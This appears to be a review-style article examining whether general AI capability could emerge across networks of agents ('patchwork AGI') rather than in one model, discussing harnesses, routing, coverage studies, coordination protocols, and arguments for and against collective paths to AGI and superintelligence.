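# Whether general AI capability can be spread across many systems instead of held in one model

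## What it means for general capability to be spread across systems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. Most work on the subject assumes that AGI would appear in one model that a single developer would train, test and release. But a group of AI systems might have general capability that no member has, roughly as a hospital can treat illnesses that none of its doctors could treat alone. Whether this can happen, and whether the result would count as AGI, depends partly on what AI systems can do and partly on how AGI is defined.

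*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which four agents produce a financial analysis report. Agent A coordinates the work and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures to analyse trends, and Agent A writes up the results. According to the paper, the group can do financial analysis although none of the four agents can do it alone. The example is an illustration, not an experiment, and it leaves open why one agent could not do everything. The model inside the agent might lack the skill, or the agent might not have been given a search tool and a way to run code.

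### Models, agents and harnesses

A model is one trained neural network with a fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Given some text or images, it returns an output and stops. An agent is a model run in a loop: the model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. The harness is the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions for this loop. For example, Anthropic's documentation describes its coding product, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it (cited in *What makes a harness a harness*, 2026). A system is anything assessed as a unit, whether a model, an agent with its harness, or several agents together. A team is several agents that exchange information while working on one task.

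The harness affects an agent's performance more than its supporting role suggests. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a comparison in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 2% of 50 coding tasks in one harness and 12% in another. The paper cautions that the comparison did not equalise computing power. Even so, an agent's failure at a task is weak evidence that its model lacks the ability.

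*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to the financial example, but without that problem. Kim, Gu and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same tools and prompts and tested both on the work of an entry-level financial analyst. Single agents averaged a 34.9% success rate, and teams with a coordinator averaged 63.1%. Different tools cannot explain that gap. But single agents did complete about a third of the work, so the averages show that teams succeed more often, not that they can do work no single agent can.

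Researchers do not agree on a definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the same system can count as AGI under one definition and fail under another. Some definitions are based on economic value and others on the share of human occupations that a machine could fill, so a group of systems might meet one definition but not another.

### Copied, divided and joint capability

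Copied capability is capability that several models each have in full. Ten copies of a model that translates Portuguese will translate ten times as many pages in an hour as one copy, but they still cannot read a circuit diagram if one copy cannot.

Divided capability means that each model in a group has only some of the abilities that the group has as a whole. For example, one model might translate Portuguese and another might read circuit diagrams. A router, a component that decides which model receives a task, can send each request to the model that can handle it, so the two models don't need to communicate with each other.

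A group shows joint capability when its members interact to complete a task that none of them completes alone. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) gives a small example. A puzzle has twelve possible answers and sixteen clue cards, each stating one logical constraint on the correct answer. Several AI workers each see a few cards, never enough to determine the answer. They copy their cards into a shared table, software checks the entries against the cards, and a final model call reads the table and answers. When three workers held two cards each, many clues were missing from the table and the answer was correct 26% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96% when three workers held four cards each, and to 100% when four workers covered all sixteen cards.

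A group whose members are not general could be general only through divided or joint capability. Let C₁, …, Cₙ be the sets of tasks that the n members can each do alone, and let T be the set of tasks that general intelligence requires. If the members are copies, their sets are identical, so the union of the sets covers no more of T than any one set does. If the members differ, the union may contain T even though no single set does. Joint capability adds tasks that lie outside the union.

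This argument assumes that a model either can or can't do a task, which is seldom true. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and a verifier (a test, proof checker or scorer) can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Making N independent attempts and keeping the one the verifier scores highest is called best-of-N. Running many copies of a model can therefore make a rare success dependable, but so can a single agent that tries 100 times, and no number of copies will help if the chance of success is zero.

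Joint capability can come from dividing information, as with Han's cards, which is different from dividing skill. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives the extreme case. Three agents hold one random bit each, and the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Knowing one or two bits leaves the answer at even odds, while knowing all three settles it. The group has knowledge that no member has, yet any member could work out the answer if given the other two bits.

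A group may also fail to combine the pieces of information its members hold. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, four agents must choose whether to evacuate to a hill, a town beyond a tunnel or a city beyond a bridge. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill, so the hill looks like a poor choice. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts favour the hill. Across 65 tasks of this kind and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents that received all the facts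 did so 80.7% of the time.

For AGI, the more telling case is a group whose members have all the facts but lack ability. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to this. Every agent had the same model and task description. Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams of ten, each with its own workspace and access to a forum where teammates could share notes. On a hard exercise in formal mathematics, scored from 0 to 100, the best of 100 lone agents reached 19.0 and the best of ten teams reached 54.8. Since the agents began as copies, the extra points must have come from what they shared. The best team still earned only partial credit, so the result does not show a group finishing a job that its members could not. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), how far a group of identical models can improve on its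 members is still an open research question.

### How systems affect one another

Divided capability requires someone or something to send each task to the right system, and joint capability requires the systems to share information. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Superminds Test* that agents that never read each other's outputs amount to a set of independent agents, however capable each one is.

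Systems can affect each other most directly by assigning tasks, as when Agent A in the financial example decides which agents will search and which will calculate. They can also exchange messages while they work. Or one system can publish a result, a program or a piece of advice that another finds and uses later, perhaps without either system's developers planning it. MoltBook, a social platform with more than two million AI agents, offers many opportunities for this, but the *Superminds Test* experiments found no collective gain there, largely because most posts received no reply.

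The remaining route is training, in which two models may learn from the same public text or developers may train one model on another's outputs, a practice called distillation. Training changes a model's weights, so the model keeps what it has learned even if it loses its connection to the others. Assignment, messages and published outputs leave the weights unchanged, so a disconnected system loses what the others contributed. If a translation model learns to read circuit diagrams from a model that already can, both models then have that skill, so the capability is copied instead of divided across the group. Enough training of this kind could produce a single general model that makes the group unnecessary.

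### Distributed training and mixture-of-experts models

Training one model across many computers differs from spreading capability across many models. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained a language model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards and ordinary internet connections. They split the network into seven consecutive stages. Each machine held only one stage, and no participant ever had the full weights.

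The run produced one network, whose training closely tracked that of a reference model trained centrally. Its abilities are those of a single model of its size, regardless of which machines hold its parts. No contributor's machine could answer a question by itself, but that does not make this a case of joint capability, because a stage performs only part of a calculation and does not attempt tasks at which it could succeed or fail.

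Mixture-of-experts models can cause a similar confusion. Many layers of such a model contain a set of small sub-networks called "experts", as *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) describes. A learned router inside the layer picks a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word) and blends their outputs. This router works within one model, whereas a router in the sense used above sends a whole task to one of several models.

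The evidence is mixed on whether experts specialise by subject, as their name suggests, with one handling law and another chemistry. An early analysis of the model Mixtral, which *RouterInterp* (2026) revisits, found that the choice of expert followed syntax more closely than topic. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did find groups of neurons within the experts that specialise by subject. In either case, an expert is a component of one model and cannot take on a task by itself. Developers can place the experts on separate machines, as DeepSeek did when training its V3 model, but together they are still one model.

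### A test for general capability in a group

General capability is spread across systems if the group succeeds where every member fails, on a matched budget and across a wide enough range of tasks.

Li and colleagues, in their MoltBook study, write a milder version of the first part as a formula:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is what agent i achieves alone on task x, and g is what the group achieves when its members interact under the arrangement I. The formula requires the group to beat its best member. A two-point lead is enough, but it may reflect fewer careless errors rather than new ability. The tasks that matter for generality are those no member can do alone, and each member needs a good harness before anyone can conclude that it can't do a task.

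A matched budget means the group and the single agent may use the same amount of compute or money. Without this condition, the benefits of working together are hard to distinguish from the benefits of making more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with 2025 results from Choi and colleagues, which cover 14 model-benchmark pairs. A single attempt by one model was correct 67.0% of the time on average. Five agents that debated were correct 71.5% of the time, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But when five agents answered independently and the majority answer won, accuracy was 74.7%, and the vote used less computation than the debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts a gain only when it is measured against a baseline that used at least as much of the resource in question.

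The choice of resource matters. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) held the number of reasoning tokens constant and found that single agents matched or outperformed teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared methods at similar total compute on a different benchmark and found that two multi-agent methods beat repeated sampling by 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points. Matching budgets would be irrelevant for a task that a single agent could never do, however large its budget. But nobody can run an agent forever to find out, so a matched budget is the practical substitute.

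The requirement of breadth comes from Tomašev and colleagues, who use "patchwork AGI" to mean general intelligence that first appears in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. To recognise one, they would look for a network that routinely solves tasks no single agent in it can solve, in enough cognitive domains to meet a threshold for general intelligence. They do not say how many domains would be enough.

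Results in one domain are a poor guide to results in another. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, coordinated teams of agents did 80.8% better than single agents at financial work but 50.3% worse at planning how to craft items in Minecraft. Across six benchmarks and four team designs, the average change from single-agent performance was −0.3%. A group could avoid the losses by giving planning tasks to one agent and using teams for finance, but it would then plan no better than that agent.

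## The argument that general intelligence may first appear in a group

The idea that intelligence can come from parts that lack it is older than language models. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made it the subject of *The Society of Mind* (1986). In one of his examples, a child builds a tower of blocks using a mental process that Minsky calls Builder, which starts other processes that find a block, grasp it and put it on the tower. Builder only switches these processes on and off, although from outside it seems to know how to build towers. The skill lies in how the processes are connected.

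Minsky was explaining how a single mind works. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky came closer to the question of separate systems in 2008, when they debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought a small team might find a design that could improve itself, and that most of the gains would stay inside the project. Hanson thought an AI's ability would depend mainly on a large stock of knowledge and specialised parts that no single project could build alone. He expected projects that traded these parts to overtake those that didn't, so the gains would spread. Yudkowsky doubted that such trade would matter much, because what one system learns is rarely usable in another with a different design.

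Large language models partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The models' ability depends on a huge stock of human knowledge, as Hanson expected, and several companies have built similar models. But developers used one general training method to put that knowledge into a single set of weights, rather than assembling it from traded parts, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, gave the fullest early account of general intelligence without a general agent. He called this approach Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and some services develop new ones. The whole is general because it can produce a service for any new task. Drexler accepted that people could build a general agent, but he argued that they would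 not need one to get the benefits of general intelligence.

The difficulty is with services that develop other services, because a service that can work out what an unfamiliar task requires and then build a system to do it already has much of what people mean by general intelligence. Drexler answered that development also breaks down into narrower tasks, such as gathering data, choosing a design and testing the result. That may be right, but someone or something still has to decide which of these tasks to do and when they have succeeded.

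### The patchwork AGI argument

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite Drexler as a predecessor, but unlike him, they are mainly concerned with a network that nobody designed as a whole. They start from the uneven skills of today's agents, which vary with each agent's tools and harness. Cost gives businesses a reason to keep many specialists, and common protocols let the specialists find and use one another. If delegation works well enough, the network could cover the range of human tasks before any one agent does.

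The evidence for uneven skills is that models can reason at PhD level on hard problems and still make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents can't complete long tasks, and that most models have a time horizon below three hours in software engineering. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Newer measurements are higher. METR, the research organisation behind this measure, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but its tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

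Longer task horizons remove one reason for dividing work among agents, at least in software. Models' skills may still be uneven, since a model could work through two days of programming and still misread a diagram. But unevenness helps a group only if some members are strong where others are weak. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian press report on an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, current models remain limited in their ability to learn continually and form fundamentally new concepts. If every model has these gaps, connecting the models will not fill them.

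Harnesses are a second source of specialisation. A harness for legal work might supply case databases and make the model check each citation. Tomašev and colleagues point out that such a harness can make an agent better in its own field but worse elsewhere, so a network of differently equipped agents could have complementary skills. The agents do differ as currently equipped, but a developer can move a model from one harness to another without retraining it. If all the specialists run on the same model, one agent could do all their work by switching harnesses. The group would still save time and might keep its notes better organised, but it would have no wider a range of skills than that one agent.

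### Whether specialists stay cheaper

Tomašev and colleagues start from the premise that frontier models, the most capable available, cost too much for most tasks. Businesses therefore choose cheaper models that are good enough, and this demand creates a market of specialist models. They expect this to continue even if frontier models become much cheaper, because a specialist might still cost slightly less.

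A slightly lower price may not be enough. Suppose a specialist costs s per task, checking its answer costs v, and it fails with probability p, in which case the task goes to a general model at price g. If the general model always succeeds, trying the specialist first costs s + v + pg on average. That is cheaper than using the general model from the start only if

s + v < (1 − p)g

For example, suppose the specialist costs 10 cents, checking its answer costs 5 cents, and it fails 20% of the time. If the general model costs $1, trying the specialist first costs 35 cents on average and saves 65 cents. If the general model's price falls to 20 cents, trying the specialist first costs 19 cents on average and saves only one cent. Once the general model's price reaches 18.75 cents, trying the specialist first saves nothing, even though the specialist itself is still much cheaper.

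The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) reports in *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」* that OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-5.6 family, by 80% in July 2026, three weeks after its general release. Luna competes with specialists for low-cost work but is a general-purpose model. This exposes a gap in the economic premise, because a cheap model need not complement a larger one. If the larger model can do everything the small one can, a business still has good reason to use both, but the pair covers no more tasks than the larger model does alone.

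The premise is stronger where a specialist is both better and cheaper to run. A chess engine beats a general language model at chess and uses far less computing power. But a general agent can call a chess engine as a tool. Specialists could therefore remain in use indefinitely in an economy centred on a general model, and in that case general intelligence would not have appeared first in the group.

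### Protocols and delegation

Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of common protocols may matter as much as the agents' skills, because specialised agents that cannot communicate would remain isolated. Their paper lists MCP among the agent-to-agent protocols and expands the initials as "Message Passing Coordination", but the MCP that Anthropic released in 2024 is the Model Context Protocol, which connects an agent to tools and data sources. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in 2025, is for exchanges between agents.

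Connecting to tools helps a single agent as much as a group. Once a company makes its document parser available through MCP, a general agent can call it directly and has less need of a document specialist. A2A does favour groups, since it lets an agent hand work to another agent whose model and harness it can't inspect. But a common format only ensures that the second agent can read the request, not that its answer will be correct.

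Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to grow unevenly. Electricity and information technology spread slowly because firms had to reorganise before they could benefit, and agents may spread slowly for the same reason. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will stay sparse and general intelligence will take longer to appear, but if standards reduce the cost to almost nothing, the network could become dense very quickly.

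The last premise is that agents can delegate work to one another. An orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts, could send each part to the agent with the best skill or tools for it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a better orchestrator could suddenly turn an existing network into a patchwork AGI, even if the other agents did not improve. They also think a network might not need an orchestrator if agents can search directories for skilled agents, ask them for help or buy skills in a market.

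One worry is that the orchestrator would have to be an AGI itself. Suppose someone asks whether a town should build a clinic beside a river. The orchestrator has to identify that the question involves flood risk, patient numbers and loans, and detect if the flood estimate assumes a new embankment that the budget leaves out. Its understanding has to be nearly as broad as the range of tasks the network accepts, though it need not be able to model a flood. A family doctor similarly needs broad knowledge to decide which specialist a patient should see.

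Current language models arguably have more breadth than depth, so they may suit the role of orchestrator. The most plausible patchwork AGI would then have a broad but shallow model at the centre and deeper specialists around it. In a market without an orchestrator, buyers would still have to judge which skill they need and whether they received it.

Tomašev and colleagues also allow people into the network, where they might supply legal standing, trusted relationships or a physical body. This makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy but less informative, because a firm with enough human employees can already do the full range of human tasks, whatever its software can do.

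### The case for one general model

Many AI researchers would expect a single model to reach general intelligence first, or so soon after a group that the difference hardly matters. One reason is that general models acquire specialist skills. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model with extra medical training, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. Later that year Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that GPT-4 scored 90.2% on the same test with no extra medical training. They changed only the prompts and the way they combined its answers.

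One exam doesn't prove that specialists always lose, and those methods needed several calls to the model for each question. But general models have an advantage, because their developers can add a specialist's training data, or train on the specialist's outputs, and keep everything the model could already do. A specialist that learned all the other systems' skills would become a general model.

Sharing context is another advantage of a single model. When one model reads a contract and then calculates its cost, the whole contract is available during the calculation. When one agent reads the contract and sends another a summary, whatever the summary omits is lost. Information theory has an exact version of this, called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M a message computed from C. Then

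I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No summary can contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. The hidden-fact experiment by Li, Naito and Shirado, in which single agents with all the facts did far better than groups that had to exchange them, shows how much can be lost in practice.

However, the inequality concerns the information present, which a model may fail to use. A short, accurate summary can be more useful than a thousand pages in which the model misses the relevant clause. Some material is also too long for one model to read at once. A single model therefore has the advantage when the whole problem fits comfortably in its context, but this advantage shrinks as the problem grows.

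Of the objections to the patchwork hypothesis, the one based on training is probably the hardest to answer. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems that act and learn from the results would win out over systems that only give answers. A system that learns from final results can also learn which data to collect and which calculations are worth doing.

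He was writing about tools and agents, but the reasoning also applies to groups. If developers train five parts separately, each part learns to pass its own test but not to produce what the other parts need. If each part also succeeds 95% of the time, independently, and one failure ruins the result, the whole succeeds only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the time. Training the five together on the final result, called end-to-end training, can teach an early part to avoid the mistakes that do the most damage later.

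Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that building researchers' own understanding of a problem into AI programs helps for a while, but general methods that can use more computing power eventually do better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. A team of researcher, writer and critic agents has a human theory of how to divide work built into it. By Sutton's reasoning, this design should help now but hold the system back later.

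Both arguments have good replies. Developers can train several models together to improve the group's result, so end-to-end training doesn't require a single set of weights. Sutton criticizes structure designed by hand, and a group that learned its own division of labour would be another way to use more computing power. End-to-end training also needs a score for the final result and access to every part, which nobody has when the agents belong to rival companies.

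But this last reply establishes only that the agents can't learn together, which is no reason to expect them to outperform a model whose parts can. Their advantage is instead that a business can connect two existing agents in an afternoon, while training a new general model takes months. So a group can have a combination of skills before any single model does, and keep that lead until a developer trains a model on the same skills.

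The word "first" also makes the patchwork hypothesis easier to satisfy than it seems. A group that includes the best available model can always give that model the whole task, so a perfectly run group would never do worse than its best member and would reach any threshold for AGI no later than that member did. Real groups lose some performance to bad delegation. How much the hypothesis matters depends on how long after a group a single model would reach the threshold. A gap of two weeks would make the hypothesis true but of little importance, while a gap of ten years would matter a great deal.

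The case for a group thus depends on how fast individual models improve, which the premises about specialists and protocols can't settle. According to a December 2026 report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*, Tomašev and his co-authors accept that there is no convincing evidence yet of a group with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence, and that AGI may instead arise in one universal model.

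### Stronger claims for groups

Some researchers are more confident that AGI will come from groups of systems. *Holos* (2026), which presents a large system of language-model agents, calls collective intelligence an arguably more plausible path to AGI than a single universal learner. *Position* (2026) defends a similar view, citing Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem states that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so no single method can be best at everything.

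The theorem alone does not favour groups, because a router with a hundred specialists is also a method, and its average performance over every possible problem is no better than any other method's. *Position* accepts that AGI only has to succeed at tasks in the human world, which have structure that a method can exploit. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that a system can do better by splitting tasks into linked smaller ones and giving each to an agent with a suitable bias. That may be true, but one large model might learn to divide tasks the same way internally.

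In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue from biology and history that the picture of a single giant mind that improves itself is almost certainly wrong, because earlier leaps in intelligence were social. They point out, for instance, that intelligence in primates increased with the size of their social groups, not with the difficulty of their habitats. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) apply the idea to AGI in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggesting that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can.

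The comparison with primates is suggestive, but it leaves out an important difference. People can't merge their brains, so they can combine what they know only by cooperating, while developers can often combine the skills of two models by training a third. Evans and colleagues also report that advanced reasoning models simulate a conversation among several perspectives while they work, and that this makes their answers more accurate. This example fits the opposing case at least as well. If they are right, intelligence may be social in the sense they intend and still fit inside one model.

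*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) makes a case for many parts that doesn't depend on interaction between them. It compares general intelligence to an archipelago in which each island is an isolated expert. It argues that human intelligence consists mostly of brittle expertise in particular fields, so it would be unfair to demand more unity from a machine. This supports divided capability, whereas the argument made by Evans and his co-authors requires joint capability. Isolated experts can cover known fields well, but a question that lies between two fields has no expert to answer it.

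In *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* (2025), Kalesha Bullard, a research scientist at DeepMind, proposes using a coalitional skill game to study which groups of agents could complete tasks that no single agent could. The game treats agents as players with different skills. This makes the problem precise, but the answers depend on how well a list of skills predicts what agents can do together.

In *The Missing Layer of AGI* (2025), the computer scientist Edward Chang emphasizes coordination itself. He compares a language model to an ocean of patterns and argues that AGI lacks the net, a layer that selects patterns and holds them to a goal. His proposed layer makes agents debate, uses a judge to filter out weak arguments and keeps a lasting memory. This supports the idea that better coordination could bring a sudden gain. But the patterns could all come from one model, so his argument doesn't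 require a group with different skills.

An author at RAND, an American policy research institute, makes the boldest claim in an October 2026 publication, arguing that a distributed superintelligence already exists because millions of models and agents together have capabilities that no single model has. He attributes AI's power to properties such as speed, memory, low cost and ease of copying, which amplify ordinary intelligence.

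Those properties could change the world, but most of them add only copied capability. Exceeding every single model is also a much lower bar than superintelligence, which usually means outperforming large groups of human experts in almost every field. The ecosystem of models may well exceed every single model, at least through divided capability, but that doesn't make it superintelligent, especially if most of its members never exchange anything useful.

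### Groups after AGI

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper of June 2026, puts groups at a later stage. It describes four routes by which AI might progress from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), one of which is the coordination of many AGI agents. The agents might form a fully automated company, with something like beliefs and aims that differ from its members'. They might instead trade in a market, where prices and auctions would direct the work without anyone understanding the whole. Or a central coordinator might direct them.

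The paper presents larger models and more computing power as the most promising of the four routes, according to 一色. But computing power also determines how many agents can run. In one of the paper's thought experiments, models stop improving while effective computing power keeps growing tenfold a year. A world that could run 1,000 AGI agents at the start could run 100 million five years later. The paper raises the question of whether anyone could be sure that 100 million agents would still fall short of superintelligence.

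According to Genewein's essay *Что будет после AGI*, more and faster agents might be enough for some forms of superintelligence, but numbers alone don't guarantee every ability that superintelligence would require. Coordination losses grow with the number of agents, and errors can spread from one agent to another.

Members of a group of AGIs can check each other's work more easily than members of a patchwork, because each could in principle understand what the others are doing. In a patchwork, a document specialist may have no way to tell that a financial specialist has made a mistake. *From AGI to ASI* therefore lends little support to the claim that a group would reach general intelligence before its members do. It leaves room for that claim if individual models stall just short of AGI, since developers would then have both the time and a strong reason to find out what a group of them could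 do. According to 一色, the paper considers a stall before AGI, with low confidence, to be one of the two likelier outcomes, the other being a fairly smooth passage from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence.

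## Combining models that are good at different things

The simplest way to combine models is to send each task to whichever model does it best. The models never exchange anything, so this can give the group divided capability but not joint capability. The gain depends on how often the models fail on the same tasks and on whether a router can predict which model will succeed.

### Coverage and routing

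A group's coverage is the share of tasks that at least one member solves. If Sᵢ is the set of tasks that model i solves, out of N tasks in all, then

C = |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ| / N

A perfect router would score exactly C. A real router sometimes picks a model that fails when another would have succeeded. If it finds a successful model for a fraction r of the tasks that have one, the group solves a fraction rC of all tasks. To beat a best member that solves a fraction b alone, the router needs

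r > b / C

Suppose three models solve 60, 50 and 40 of 100 tasks. If they fail independently, all three fail on 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%, so coverage is 88. If their successes are nested, so that the second model solves only tasks the first also solves, and the third only tasks the second solves, coverage is 60, and the two weaker models add nothing except perhaps a lower price. The table adds a case between these two and a router that finds a successful model 80% of the time.

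| How the models' successes overlap | Coverage | Tasks solved with an 80% router | r needed to match the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 88 | about 70 | 68% |
| Partly overlapping | 70 | 56 | 86% |
| Fully nested | 60 | 48 | 100% |

An 80% router sounds good, but with coverage of 70 it solves four fewer tasks than sending everything to the first model.

With a verifier, the group can try the strongest model, check the answer, and move on to the next model if the answer is wrong, so it doesn't have to choose one model in advance. If the verifier is perfect and the models fail independently, the group solves all 88 tasks and needs only 1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.6 attempts per task on average. If the verifier instead accepts one wrong answer in ten, the group solves about 84. Proof checkers and good software tests make this practical in formal mathematics and programming, but nothing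 comparable exists for legal advice or business plans.

Voting is a poor substitute when the models differ in quality. In the independent case, at least two of the three models are right on only 50 of the 100 tasks, so a majority vote can do worse than the first model alone. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found the same pattern in practice. It compared the majority vote of each of the 455 possible groups of three from 15 models with the group's best member. Voting lowered accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points on a hard set of questions and 2 points on an easier one, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When the models were about equally good, combining three answers from different models beat combining three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points.

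Neither a router nor a verifier helps with a task that needs two models' skills at once. Suppose a technician has a circuit diagram with its labels and warnings in Portuguese. The translation model can't follow the circuit and the diagram model can't read the warnings, so whichever model the router picks will fail. Someone could pass the translated labels to the diagram model, but then the models are exchanging information, which goes beyond routing or verifying.

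Chen states this limit formally. If every model fails on a share β of tasks, any method that returns one of the models' answers is right at most 1 − β of the time, which is the group's coverage. The limit applies to routers and votes, and to cascades, which try a cheap model first and a more expensive one if the first answer seems unreliable. It doesn't apply to a method that writes a new answer from several drafts.

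### Measured coverage

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers that software can check. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, pooled 127 runs of many different models. The best single run solved 29% of the 290 problems. Together, the runs solved 165 of them, or 57%, counting a problem as solved if any run solved it.

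Most of this twofold increase came from repeated attempts rather than from differences in what the models could solve. GPT-5 alone solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs, and ChatGPT Agent alone solved 49% in 16 runs. The whole pool solved 8 percentage points more than ChatGPT Agent, using about eight times as many runs.

Epoch AI sorted the runs into six batches, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 solved problems were solved in at least two batches. ChatGPT Agent alone solved 14 of the other 25. Epoch AI attributes this to web search, which no other system in the pool had, so the largest sign of specialisation probably came from a harness rather than a model. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other batch did.

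Even two runs of the same model can look like two specialists, because they can solve different problems. In tests described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers the hardest FrontierMath problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both.

Before those tests, Epoch AI had recorded only eight Tier 4 problems solved by any model, and GPT-5 Pro matched that total alone in two runs. The lead a group gets from combining existing models may not last long.

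Other studies also find that coverage exceeds the score of the best single model.

| Source | Tasks | Models | Best single model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Chen | Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Chen | Graduate-level science, multiple choice (GPQA-Diamond) | 52 | 84.6% | 100% |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench* | 15 datasets, including mathematics, code and logic | 20 small models | 68.0% | 91.6% |

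Coverage of 100% on graduate-level science does not mean that the 52 models together know all the science in the test, because some of the right answers could be guesses. On a question with four options, 20 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 99.7% of the time. To test the effect of the format, Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions and had a panel of five language models grade the written answers. For 10 of these questions, no model gave a correct answer, although at least one model had answered each of them correctly in the multiple-choice version. The best model's score also fell, from 91% to 77%, so the group's potential lead over the best model stayed at roughly ten points.

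Models' scores in law also depend on the question format. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access. The best answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when writing its own answers. A group's coverage of multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that it could do a lawyer's work.

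### What real routers achieve

Li and colleagues also tested how much of the available gain routers can capture. With 20 small models of about 7 billion parameters each, random routing scored 48.8% and the best router 71.9%, according to the averages collected in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026). On questions that at least one model answered correctly, the best router chose a successful model just under 80% of the time, while always using the best single model would have succeeded about 74% of the time. Choosing a successful model whenever one existed would have scored 23.6 points higher than the best single model, and the router gained about four of those points.

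The routers seem to have learned mainly which model is good at which subject. Using the single best model for each dataset, chosen with knowledge of the results, would have scored 73.1%, only slightly more than the best router. The rest of the gap comes from differences within subjects, where one model solves one algebra problem and another model solves the next. On 410 questions that at most three models answered correctly, two of the leading routers scored 24.6% and 23.2%. Random choice would have scored at most 15%, so these routers had a limited ability to find the few models that could answer correctly.

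Li and colleagues also tried routing among 13 large models, including GPT-5, which had the highest average score. The best routers improved on GPT-5's accuracy by up to 4%, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. A commercial router from OpenRouter, which chose from its own set of models, scored 24.7% below GPT-5. At least with these models, good routing was more useful for saving money than for doing new things.

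Chen's routers did worse. On a mix of mostly easier questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and at least one model was right on 96.7% of the questions, so a router could gain at most 4.4 points. The best of his four routers closed about 9% of that gap, which Chen could not distinguish from zero. He also gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to pick a model for each question, but it picked the same one every time. His explanation is that the wording of a question reveals little about which strong model will get it right when they disagree.

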